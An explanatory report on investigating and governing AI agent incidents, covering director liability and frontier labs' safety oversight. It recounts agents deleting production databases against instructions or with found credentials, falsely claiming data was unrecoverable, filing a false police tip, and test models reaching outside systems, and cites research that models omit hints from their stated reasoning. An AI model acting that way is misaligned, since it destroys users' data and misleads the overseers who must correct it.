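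The company can also give the agent the same inputs 100 times, in a copy of the system that cannot move money. This test would be impossible with an employee. If the agent pays 97 times, the company should expect the same result whenever a similar email succeeds. If it pays three times, the original payment was unusual. The test requires the same model version and settings, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time investigators ask for it.

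### The records an investigation needs

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Instruction | What someone asked the agent to do, and on what conditions |
| Permissions in force | What the agent's credentials and limits allowed at the time |
| Information seen | Which documents, data and tool results the agent had read |
| Checks run | Which controls tested the action, and whether anyone overrode a warning |
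| Approver | Who agreed to the action, and what that person could see |
| Result | What changed, and whether anyone reversed it |

Investigators should be able to tell from the instruction and the permissions whether the agent exceeded its authority. The information available and the checks made help them separate a wrong decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly. They can examine the result last to limit hindsight bias.

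Companies often keep a record of current permissions but not of old ones. If an administrator tightens an agent's access an hour after an incident, investigators may find settings that make the action look impossible. The same problem arises with the information people relied on. In March 2026 Amazon described an incident at its online store in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. To judge the engineer fairly, investigators would need the advice and the wiki page as they stood that day, since staff may have corrected the page afterwards.

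Outsiders who want to investigate ask for similar records. After Anthropic disclosed its first three cases, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) asked the company to publish its logs and to say when each test began, when the model got into other companies' systems, when Anthropic found out and when it stopped the model. In a follow-up letter, the office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests and who was responsible for reading them.

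An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these records. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average. Newer models may do better, but investigators should still check their explanations. Asking the agent afterwards is even less reliable, because its answer may be plausible but false.

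### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. SFist (2025) reports that he had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. This was false, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's account, a recoverable loss might have become permanent. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is not good evidence of why it deleted the data.

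By Lemkin's account, the agent clearly exceeded its authority. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the deletion and wrote that it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring data, and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Separating the databases matters most because it does not depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

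### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had caused an outage at Amazon's cloud business the previous December. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the newspaper that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the outage lasted 13 hours and that the newspaper reported at least two outages. It also says that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, with no mandatory review by a colleague.

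Amazon disputed this in a statement, which Quinn (2026) dates to 20 February in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. The company blamed "user error" in setting access controls, not AI, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and called the report of a second outage entirely false. Amazon nevertheless began requiring peer review for access to live systems.

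Both explanations could be true. The access settings may explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. A human engineer with the same access might have looked for a less drastic repair. If the role gave Kiro more power than the responsible managers intended, the deletion may have exceeded its authority even though the system allowed it. If they did intend Kiro to have that power, investigators need to decide whether deletion was a reasonable repair given the information available.

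The public evidence does not show which account is correct. Amazon has not published the engineer's instruction, the role's intended permissions or any request for approval that Kiro made. Amazon also has a commercial interest in defending the tool, while the newspaper relied on anonymous sources. The peer review is sensible either way, because a second engineer could catch a bad deletion whether a person or an agent proposed it.

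### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, a small software company, lost its live database to a coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a programming tool. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident online in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted under the name lifeof_jer. A single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider, took nine seconds to delete the data and the backups stored with it.

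The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found. Staff had created the token for managing web addresses, and according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, the company had not realised that it also allowed deletions like this. The deletion therefore exceeded any authority the company had knowingly given.

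The "confession" was the agent's list of the safety rules it had broken. The Verge warns readers to be sceptical because some of the details came from the agent itself. Railway's record of the request is better evidence because it can show which token the agent used and what it deleted.

Crane blamed both vendors for systemic failures. But PocketOS was also partly responsible, because it had left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Railway later restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Cursor and Anthropic had made no similar statements by then. The delay allows a bad deletion to be stopped if someone notices it within two days, even if nobody recognised it in advance.

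### The Philadelphia police tip, July 2026

The agents at Replit and PocketOS appear to have exceeded their authority. An agent at Anthropic stayed within the wording of its instructions but still did something it should not have done.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a police tip form. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

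Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists a tip to the police among the forms that Claude should not have submitted. If investigators go by the written instructions, they would find that the tip was within the model's authority but wrong on the information available, since nothing the model had seen supported it. One could argue instead that the model exceeded its authority, because any employee would understand that permission to fill in forms does not include lying to the police. Investigators should therefore also record the gap in the instructions, or the next test may repeat it.

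The dispute was over the delay rather than the cause. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic published its report on 9 October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so it did not reach an investigator. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. This is much broader than a ban on submitting forms, and it covers actions that nobody has thought to prohibit.

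### What incident-reporting rules ask

The public learned of these incidents mostly from customers' posts, journalists and the companies' own statements. Some firms must also report incidents to a regulator.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to record incidents that affect their computer systems and to report the major ones. An incident is generally major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of six thresholds. A firm can meet a threshold if, for example:

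- more than 10% of the clients using a service, or more than 100,000 clients, are affected
- a service that supports a critical function is down for more than two hours
- the incident has an impact in at least two EU countries
- the costs and losses exceed €100,000.

The firm must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final report, which must give the root cause, is due within a month of the intermediate one.

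Impact therefore largely determines what a firm reports. If a bank's payment service shuts down for three hours at a cost of €150,000, the bank must report it, whether the cause was an agent acting without permission or a software update that managers had approved. A £9,400 payment to a fraudster would normally fall far below the reporting thresholds.

Permission matters in one of DORA's tests for a major incident. If a successful, malicious and unauthorised intrusion affects a critical service and may cause data losses, the incident is major without having to meet a second threshold. But the word "malicious" seems to exclude an agent that strays into a bank's systems without anyone intending harm, as apparently happened at WorkOS.

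The final report classifies the root cause as malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error or an external event. As with the Basel loss categories, none of these labels would show that an agent lacked permission. DORA also requires a review after a major incident disrupts a firm's core activities. The review must determine whether staff followed procedures and whether their response worked, and the regulator can ask what the firm changed.

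It makes sense for an initial incident report to start with impact. Four hours into an outage, a regulator needs to know whether other banks are in danger, and the firm may not yet know what its agent was allowed to do. This reason is much weaker for the final report, because by then the firm should be able to state whether the action exceeded the agent's authority, was wrong given the information available, or was reasonable but turned out badly.

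Unauthorised actions that did little damage led to an American requirement in October 2026 that AI companies disclose and fix security incidents involving their models (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the requirement. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. The department had processed none of them, and the model had not compromised the department's systems. Under thresholds like DORA's, the applications would probably have gone unreported. The White House statement specified no penalties for companies that fail to comply.

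## What boards decide, what they see and when directors are liable

Managers normally report serious incidents to the board as well as to any regulator. Directors can then change what an agent is allowed to do, though they cannot reverse a payment it has made. If the harm is large enough, shareholders or a regulator may ask whether the directors had been attentive before it happened.

### From risk appetite to working limits

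In the June draft, the first of the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices was for boards and senior managers to keep AI adoption in line with the firm's business model, risk appetite and strategy. DIGIT reports that the final version contains much the same practice. Under the draft, directors setting boundaries for AI consider how autonomous a system is, what damage it could do, how it affects customers, what the law requires, and how heavily the firm depends on particular data, technology and suppliers.

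No one can configure an agent from a list of considerations alone, so the company with the purchasing agent might turn its board's views into these limits.

| What the board wants | Limit | Managers must tell the board about | Responsible manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent decides where money goes | Agents may not edit suppliers' bank details | Any attempt by an agent to do so | Finance director |
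| Agents handle routine purchases only | Agents may not accept contracts longer than a year | Any longer contract that an agent accepts | Head of purchasing |
| Fraud losses stay small | £50,000 a year | Any single loss above £5,000 | Finance director |
| Purchasing can continue without the AI supplier | Staff can take over within two days | Any interruption longer than a day | Head of technology |

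Editing bank details is a prohibited use, and the company can enforce the ban by withholding access. The rule on contracts limits the agent's autonomy but still allows it to buy things. The managers then pass narrower limits down to staff and agents.

The third column lists escalation triggers, the events that managers must report upwards. Without a trigger, managers decide for themselves whether bad news is worth the directors' time. The £9,400 fraud used less than a fifth of the annual loss limit, so the board might never have heard of it, but the £5,000 trigger would have put it on the board's agenda.

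Each limit has one responsible manager because people easily neglect a shared duty. If the purchasing, accounts and technology departments can each assume that another will monitor changes to bank details, perhaps none of them will.

The draft also suggests that boards regularly revisit their decisions, including decisions not to use AI. A bank may increase its risk by refusing to use AI to detect fraud. Directors need enough knowledge to make such choices, and at some large financial groups they have taken master classes designed with universities and consultants. Other firms in the draft's case study have been less ambitious and only restrict staff to specified AI tools on approved platforms.

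### What a quarterly report can hide

Once the board has set limits, it needs to know whether managers are keeping to them. The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests giving directors risk and performance reports, audit reports, and accounts of failures and how managers responded. Directors may also see measures of AI adoption, such as staff time saved. A report on the purchasing agent might look like this invented example.

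| Measure | January to March | Board's limit | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments made by the agent | 6,000 | None | None |
| Payments found to be wrong | 0.1% | 0.2% | Green |
| Losses after recoveries | £14,200 | £20,000 | Green |
| Average wait for human approval | 40 minutes | 2 hours | Green |
| Staff time saved | 900 hours | None | None |

Every measure with a limit is green, but the error rate combines two very different groups of payments. Five of the six wrong payments were among the 100 sent to recently changed bank accounts, an error rate of 5%. The other 5,900 payments included only one mistake. The agent was therefore about 300 times as likely to make a wrong payment when the account had recently changed, but a director could not tell this from the report.

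The average wait is misleading too. If managers answered 290 requests in ten minutes each and left the other ten for about 15 hours each, the average would be 40 minutes. The suppliers waiting on those ten might have stopped a delivery. The quick approvals could also mean that managers were not reading the invoices.

A report can also come too early to include some errors. If staff had compiled this one on 28 March, two days before the real supplier complained, they would have counted the £9,400 payment as correct. A company is least likely to have found its most recent errors, so each report should include corrected figures for earlier quarters.

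Boards would also benefit from a single page describing individual cases, such as every loss above £5,000 and every action outside the agent's authority. Directors do not have time to read 6,000 payment records, but they can read descriptions of five and may then ask why all five payments went to accounts that had just changed.

### How many boards say they oversee AI

No general American rule requires companies to disclose which directors oversee AI, so researchers count voluntary disclosures. The broadest count is *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) by ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. It covers 3,048 American companies, most of them much smaller than the best-known ones.

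Two other studies looked only at very large companies. Wenger (2026), in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, wrote for Glass Lewis, another adviser to shareholders, and examined the S&P 100's 2025 proxy statements, which shareholders receive before they vote. Niemann (2025), in *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures*, reported on the Fortune 100 for the accounting firm EY. According to NACD's *Cybersecurity Oversight Disclosures*, EY's analysis used the 80 of those companies that had filed their documents by 31 July 2025.

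| Study | Sample | What companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 companies, January 2026 | 8% had board-level oversight of AI |
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 | 54% had board-level oversight: about 34% through a committee and 20% through the full board |
| Niemann | 80 of the Fortune 100, 2025 | 48% included AI in the board's oversight of risk, and about 40% gave it to a committee |

Company size probably explains most of the gap between 8% and 54%. Both figures could understate board oversight, since a board may discuss AI at every meeting without the company disclosing it. They could also overstate it, because some of the companies in Niemann's study only mentioned AI in a list of risks. The share of companies assigning AI oversight to a committee rose from 11% to about 40% in a year. Some of that increase must come from new work by boards, but some probably comes from companies describing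 existing work differently.

Boards usually make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, found that only 17% of S&P 500 boards had a technology committee, up from 10% in 2018. Citigroup's board has one, and it reviews the bank's policies on generative AI. Lockheed Martin's full board keeps the main responsibility but gives parts of it to three committees, including the audit committee, which looks at AI in finance and accounting.

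A large audit committee already deals with the accounts, the auditors and often cybersecurity, so AI may get little time. Niemann found that other committees tended to disclose more about their AI work, and that more of them had that work written into their charters.

Many directors doubt that their boards know enough about AI. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 directors of American public companies, 71% said their board needed stronger AI skills. Yet only 27% considered specialised expertise very important when choosing a new director, while 81% said the same about fit with the board's culture. Henderson and Smith found that 37% of S&P 500 companies credited at least one director with AI experience, but that only 5% of all directors had it. At many companies, only one director may be able to challenge what managers say about an agent.

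### The oversight duty in Delaware

About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts set the duties of most large American boards. Directors of Delaware companies have an oversight duty, which means they must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting on central risks and to respond to its warnings. Lawyers call a claim that directors breached this duty a Caremark claim.

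Caremark was a healthcare company that paid about $250m to settle accusations that it had illegally paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight could make directors liable. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes him calling such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

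The Delaware Supreme Court gave directors' duty of oversight its present form in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50m in penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court rejected the shareholders' claim because the bank had a reasonable reporting system and the shareholders could not show that the directors had ignored warnings. Directors are liable only if they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases, shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

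Oversight is part of directors' duty of loyalty, as Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* explains. This matters because Delaware allows companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, as most large companies do, but not for bad faith.

For years, courts almost always dismissed claims that directors had failed in their oversight duties at an early stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead. Blue Bell, an American company that made only ice cream, had a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. Its managers had received test results showing listeria in its factories, but the board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule that managers must report such results. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations,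 but the court wanted evidence that the board itself had tried to monitor the company's most important risk.

The first Boeing case (2021) involved the risk from an automated system, flight control software on the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people. The court let the shareholders' claim proceed because, on the facts they alleged, the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5m, which the directors' insurers paid.

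In *McDonald's* (2023), the court extended the duty to officers, the senior executives who run a company. It let a claim proceed that the former head of human resources had ignored signs of sexual harassment. It later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem once they knew about it. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company, while other officers are responsible mainly for their own areas.

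For AI, the extension of the duty to officers could matter more than the duty on directors, because the head of technology may see logs of an agent exceeding its authority months before the board hears of it. The law professor Matera argues in *Algorithmic Oversight* that such officers must pass credible warnings upwards but do not have to guarantee that a system works.

Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. They must usually first show that the board could not decide fairly whether to sue. Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor Shareholder Does Not Show Presuit Demand Was Futile* (2024) describes a case that failed at this stage. The shareholder alleged that a telecommunications company had not stopped its parent from centralising customer data to train AI. The judge dismissed the complaint without having to decide what a board must do to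 oversee AI.

### Whether AI is a mission-critical risk

Courts examine a board's oversight more closely when a risk is mission-critical, meaning central to the company's business. Delaware has no exact test for which risks qualify. According to Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, the clearest cases involve laws that a company must obey to stay in its main business. Food safety at Blue Bell and aircraft safety at Boeing are examples.

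Directors' liability is less clear for risks that do not involve breaking a law. After hackers used SolarWinds' software to reach its customers in 2020, shareholders sued the company's directors. In 2022 the judge accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for an online service provider, but dismissed the claim because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on mortgages, another judge refused to treat a failure to foresee business losses as a failure of oversight.

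A lender that uses AI to decide every loan application would therefore have good reason to treat the program as mission-critical, since an unlawful pattern of refusals could threaten its whole business. The travel-booking agent that bought a needless ticket to Leeds would not be mission-critical, and neither would the purchasing agent unless it broke the law on a large scale.

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis's *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026), and none appears to have done so since. Recent cases have concerned other subjects. In September 2025 a Delaware court refused to dismiss claims against a drug maker's directors and officers, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). In January 2026 the Court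 of Chancery let a claim based on sexual misconduct proceed against a company's directors and chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026).

Matera thinks the existing standard will work for AI, but the evidence will change. Companies increasingly use AI to look for misconduct and filter complaints, so software affects which warnings directors receive. Directors cannot consciously ignore a warning that never reached them. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also by Matera and published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests looking for signs that the monitoring itself has failed. For example, if a bank's fraud alerts fall by half while customers' complaints about fraud double, the directors should ask whether the software still works, because doing nothing could count as ignoring a warning.

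### What the two Boeing cases say about single actions

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a Boeing 737 in flight. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors and officers again. Morgan Zurn, the judge who had let the first case proceed, dismissed the second on 13 August 2026. By then Zurn had joined Delaware's Supreme Court but was sitting in the lower court for this case (Nelles, Traps and colleagues, *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*).

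Comparing the two Boeing cases is a good way to test whether the oversight duty makes directors liable for single actions. Before the 737 MAX crashes, according to the shareholders, Boeing's board had no proper system for hearing about safety. By 2024 it had a safety committee and received detailed reports about serious, recurring problems. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) says such reports do not by themselves prove bad faith. A warning must clearly signal that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious damage, the directors must have consciously ignored it, and it must be closely related to the harm that followed.

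The duty therefore did not make the directors liable for the mistake that left one panel loose, or even for quality problems they knew about and were trying to fix. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after a widely reported event.

A single event can still lead to a lawsuit that the board loses. Shareholders can inspect certain company records before they sue, and a disaster gives them a strong reason to do so. At Blue Bell, the minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety. If a lender's automated agent sent $400m to the wrong accounts, and years of minutes never mentioned agents, shareholders might well argue that the board had no system for overseeing the company's central risk. Their case would rest on the missing system, so they would not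 need to prove which payments someone should have stopped.

The result is different if directors knew about the action beforehand. Delaware directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even when doing so is profitable. If they learned that an agent was about to pay a company on a sanctions list and deliberately allowed the payment, a court could hold them responsible for that decision. But boards rarely hear about individual payments in time to stop them.

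Shareholders can also sue under other laws. A separate federal lawsuit accusing Boeing of misleading investors about safety was still pending when the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance published *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. Because that lawsuit is about what Boeing told investors, it would not determine who should have stopped the faulty work either.

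### The UK's Senior Managers regime

The UK holds named executives responsible even if they did not act in bad faith. The Senior Managers regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms. Senior managers generally need regulators' approval before they take up their posts, and each has a written statement of responsibilities.

To penalise a senior manager under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator must prove that:

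- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible for that part of the business
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The regulator does not need to show that the manager knowingly neglected anything. Managers must also follow conduct rules, including one that requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation.

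Regulators have used these powers after a technology failure. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for days or weeks. Sabis, a sister company, built and ran the platform. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under the conduct rules. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its reliance on Sabis properly, which included checking whether Sabis was ready. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65m.

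This case came closer to judging a single action than the Delaware cases did, because the investigation concerned one migration, but the regulator was still judging how Abarca had supervised the supplier, not each technical decision. If an agent at a British bank made a huge unauthorised payment, the regulator would similarly ask whether the responsible executive had found out what the agent could do, tested its limits and dealt with earlier problems. An executive who had done so could escape a penalty even if the payment was plainly wrong.

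It may be difficult to identify the responsible executive. Responsibility for an agent that approves loans could fall to the head of lending, the head of operations or, if its risk limits were badly set, the chief risk officer. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year who should be accountable for harm caused by AI.

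### Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code

The UK Corporate Governance Code applies to many companies on the London Stock Exchange, in every industry. Provision 29 of its 2024 edition requires a new declaration about material controls, meaning those the board considers most important. These controls can cover operations and legal compliance as well as finance.

The board reviews these controls at least once a year. In the annual report, it describes how it reviewed them and declares whether they were effective at the balance sheet date, the last day of the financial year. It also describes any that were ineffective and what the company is doing about them.

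Provision 29 applies to financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026, so companies whose year ends in December will publish their first declarations in early 2027. A company may depart from the provision if it explains why. The Code does not require an outside auditor to check the declaration.

The choice of date affects what boards have to report about agents. If the telephone check on suppliers' bank details failed in March but worked by 31 December, the board could declare it effective and would not have to mention the £9,400 payment in the annual report. The board might not even treat the check as material, though it probably should if every supplier payment depends on it.

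Provision 29 is stricter than Delaware law in one respect, because it requires a British board to give an opinion on whether the controls worked. A Delaware board can satisfy the oversight duty by making a good-faith effort, even if its reporting system turns out to be poor. To give an honest opinion on the controls over an agent, directors would need compliance tests of how the agent behaved, not just a copy of its policy.

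| Rule | Who answers | When they are at fault | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's oversight duty | Directors and officers | They acted in bad faith by having no reporting system or knowingly ignoring warnings | Damages or a settlement, paid to the company |
| Senior Managers regime | The executive responsible for the area | The firm broke a rule and the executive did not take reasonable steps | A fine or a ban |
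| Provision 29 | The whole board | The board makes no declaration and does not explain why | Criticism from investors |

### Whether more directors should pay

One argument for stronger personal liability is that shareholders now bear the cost of failures. When regulators fined Citigroup's London firm £61.6m over the May 2022 trading error, the company paid, ultimately at its shareholders' expense. Executives may leave with their bonuses before a weak control causes any trouble. Shareholders could vote against directors instead, but they seldom do. Henderson and Smith found that S&P 500 directors received 96% support on average in 2026, and that chairs of audit, risk and technology committees received 97%.

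Under Delaware's standard, good records can also protect directors more than good judgement does. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often defends boards, observes that liability is rare when a company has a monitoring system suited to its main risks and documents how its committees respond to reports. A board that received the all-green report on the purchasing agent could have minutes showing that directors discussed AI every quarter, even though nobody asked about recently changed accounts.

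There is some evidence that personal responsibility changes behaviour. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the Senior Managers regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual conduct. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and few executives had received penalties by then.

The main argument against stronger liability is that directors would turn down sensible risks. Allen made a version of it in another 1996 case. A project with a 90% chance of gaining $20m and a 10% chance of losing $50m is worth $13m to the company on average. A director who owns 1% of the shares would gain $200,000 if it succeeded. But if ten directors had to repay any loss equally, each would have a 10% chance of owing $5m, and they would probably all vote no.

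Courts would also be prone to the hindsight bias that Kamin and Rachlinski found in their flood experiment. A judge who knows that an agent lost $400m may find it hard to believe that its limits ever looked reasonable. Delaware's business judgment rule addresses this by generally protecting decisions that directors make in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest, even if those decisions turn out badly.

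The size of the claims is also a problem. The CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that an $8bn oversight claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first such trial in Delaware involving a director of a public company. The parties settled on the second day. When a claim is for billions, directors may settle even if it is weak, to avoid the small chance of losing.

Making directors liable for ordinary carelessness could also discourage them from asking questions, because any detailed report they request might contain a warning that a lawyer could later accuse them of missing. The 2026 Boeing ruling helps because it does not make a board liable merely for receiving a great deal of bad news.

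It seems sensible to keep Delaware's bad-faith standard for lawsuits that could ruin a director, and to apply the British reasonable-steps test to executives who run particular systems. A fine like Abarca's is large enough to matter to an executive without making the job impossible to fill. For an AI agent, this would work only if the board named the responsible executive before the agent started work. Otherwise, several managers could each say that someone else was responsible for it.

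## Board and safety oversight inside AI companies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who answers for decisions about its AI, approves the development or release of models based on the company's risk assessments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, divide this power differently. At Anthropic and OpenAI, managers normally make the decisions, and directors check them or hear about them afterwards.

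These are all system-level decisions, but they have wider effects than a bank's approval of one credit-scoring program because thousands of other organisations may build the same model into their own agents.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on its released models and some that it uses only internally. Other staff look for weaknesses in the draft. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They report their decisions to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

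A trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The blog post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in October that one of those four seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. Until the trust fills the seat, its three directors cannot outvote the other three, who include Amodei.

A Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the trust only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because competitors' models are dangerous anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute, describes the approval requirement as an additional commitment for special cases. A veto is sensible here because a company in a race will find the argument very convenient. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret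 the policy, so one of the two people whose power the veto limits may help decide whether it applies.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers have 30 days to publish their comments, but they cannot stop a release, and Anthropic may already have decided by then. A different outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

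The position of Anthropic's trust may weaken. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put more pressure on this unusual governance structure.

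### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

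When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the position of its safety committee. The committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI can rewrite its framework at any time, but withdrawing from the agreements would be harder.

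The power to halt a release is a weaker check than a requirement for approval. An OpenAI release goes ahead unless the company's committee halts it, whereas Anthropic's Risk Report remains unapproved in a marginal-risk case if the board does nothing.

OpenAI also takes outside advice. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported plans for a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners, which would be advisory.

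According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was preparing a new version of the framework and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

### Google DeepMind

Google (2026) states that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases and that applications built on the models also go through launch reviews. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets out how the company handles severe risks from its most capable models. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, critical capabilities require a safety case, an argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate corporate governance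 body" must approve the safety case before general release.

Someone at Google has to give approval, but it is harder for outsiders to learn who could overrule that person. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on AI risk, calls the April update an improvement overall but its new governance section thin. It adds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited outside accountability.

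| Who | Power over a model | Binding or advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve the risk assessment and the plans that depend on it | Binding |
| Anthropic's board and trust | Approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk | Binding in that case; otherwise they are informed |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Publish their criticism | Advisory |
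| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommends safeguards | Advisory |
| OpenAI's leadership | Approves or rejects the recommendations | Binding unless the board's committee steps in |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Delays or halts a release | Binding |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Approves model releases | Binding |

### What California requires

"Binding" in the table mostly means binding inside the company. California has given some of these promises legal force through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

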